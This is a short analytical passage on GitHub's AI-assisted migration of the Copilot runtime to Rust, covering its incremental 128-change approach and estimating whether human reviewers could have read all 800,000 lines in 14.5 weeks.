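Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, observes that the headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in AI charges. That leaves out much of what made the project manageable. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub took about 14.5 weeks and divided the work into 128 sets of changes, with automated testing and human review. It connected the new Rust code to the old program piece by piece and kept releasing new versions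 throughout. Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code to join the two languages. GitHub did that extra work, so a fault was more likely to show up while the change that caused it was still small and recent.

Even so, the sets of changes averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they contained all the new code. One person would need 1,600 hours to read 800,000 lines once at 500 lines an hour, but 14.5 working weeks contain only 580 hours. Either several people shared the reading, or the reviewers read only some of the code and relied on the tests for the rest.
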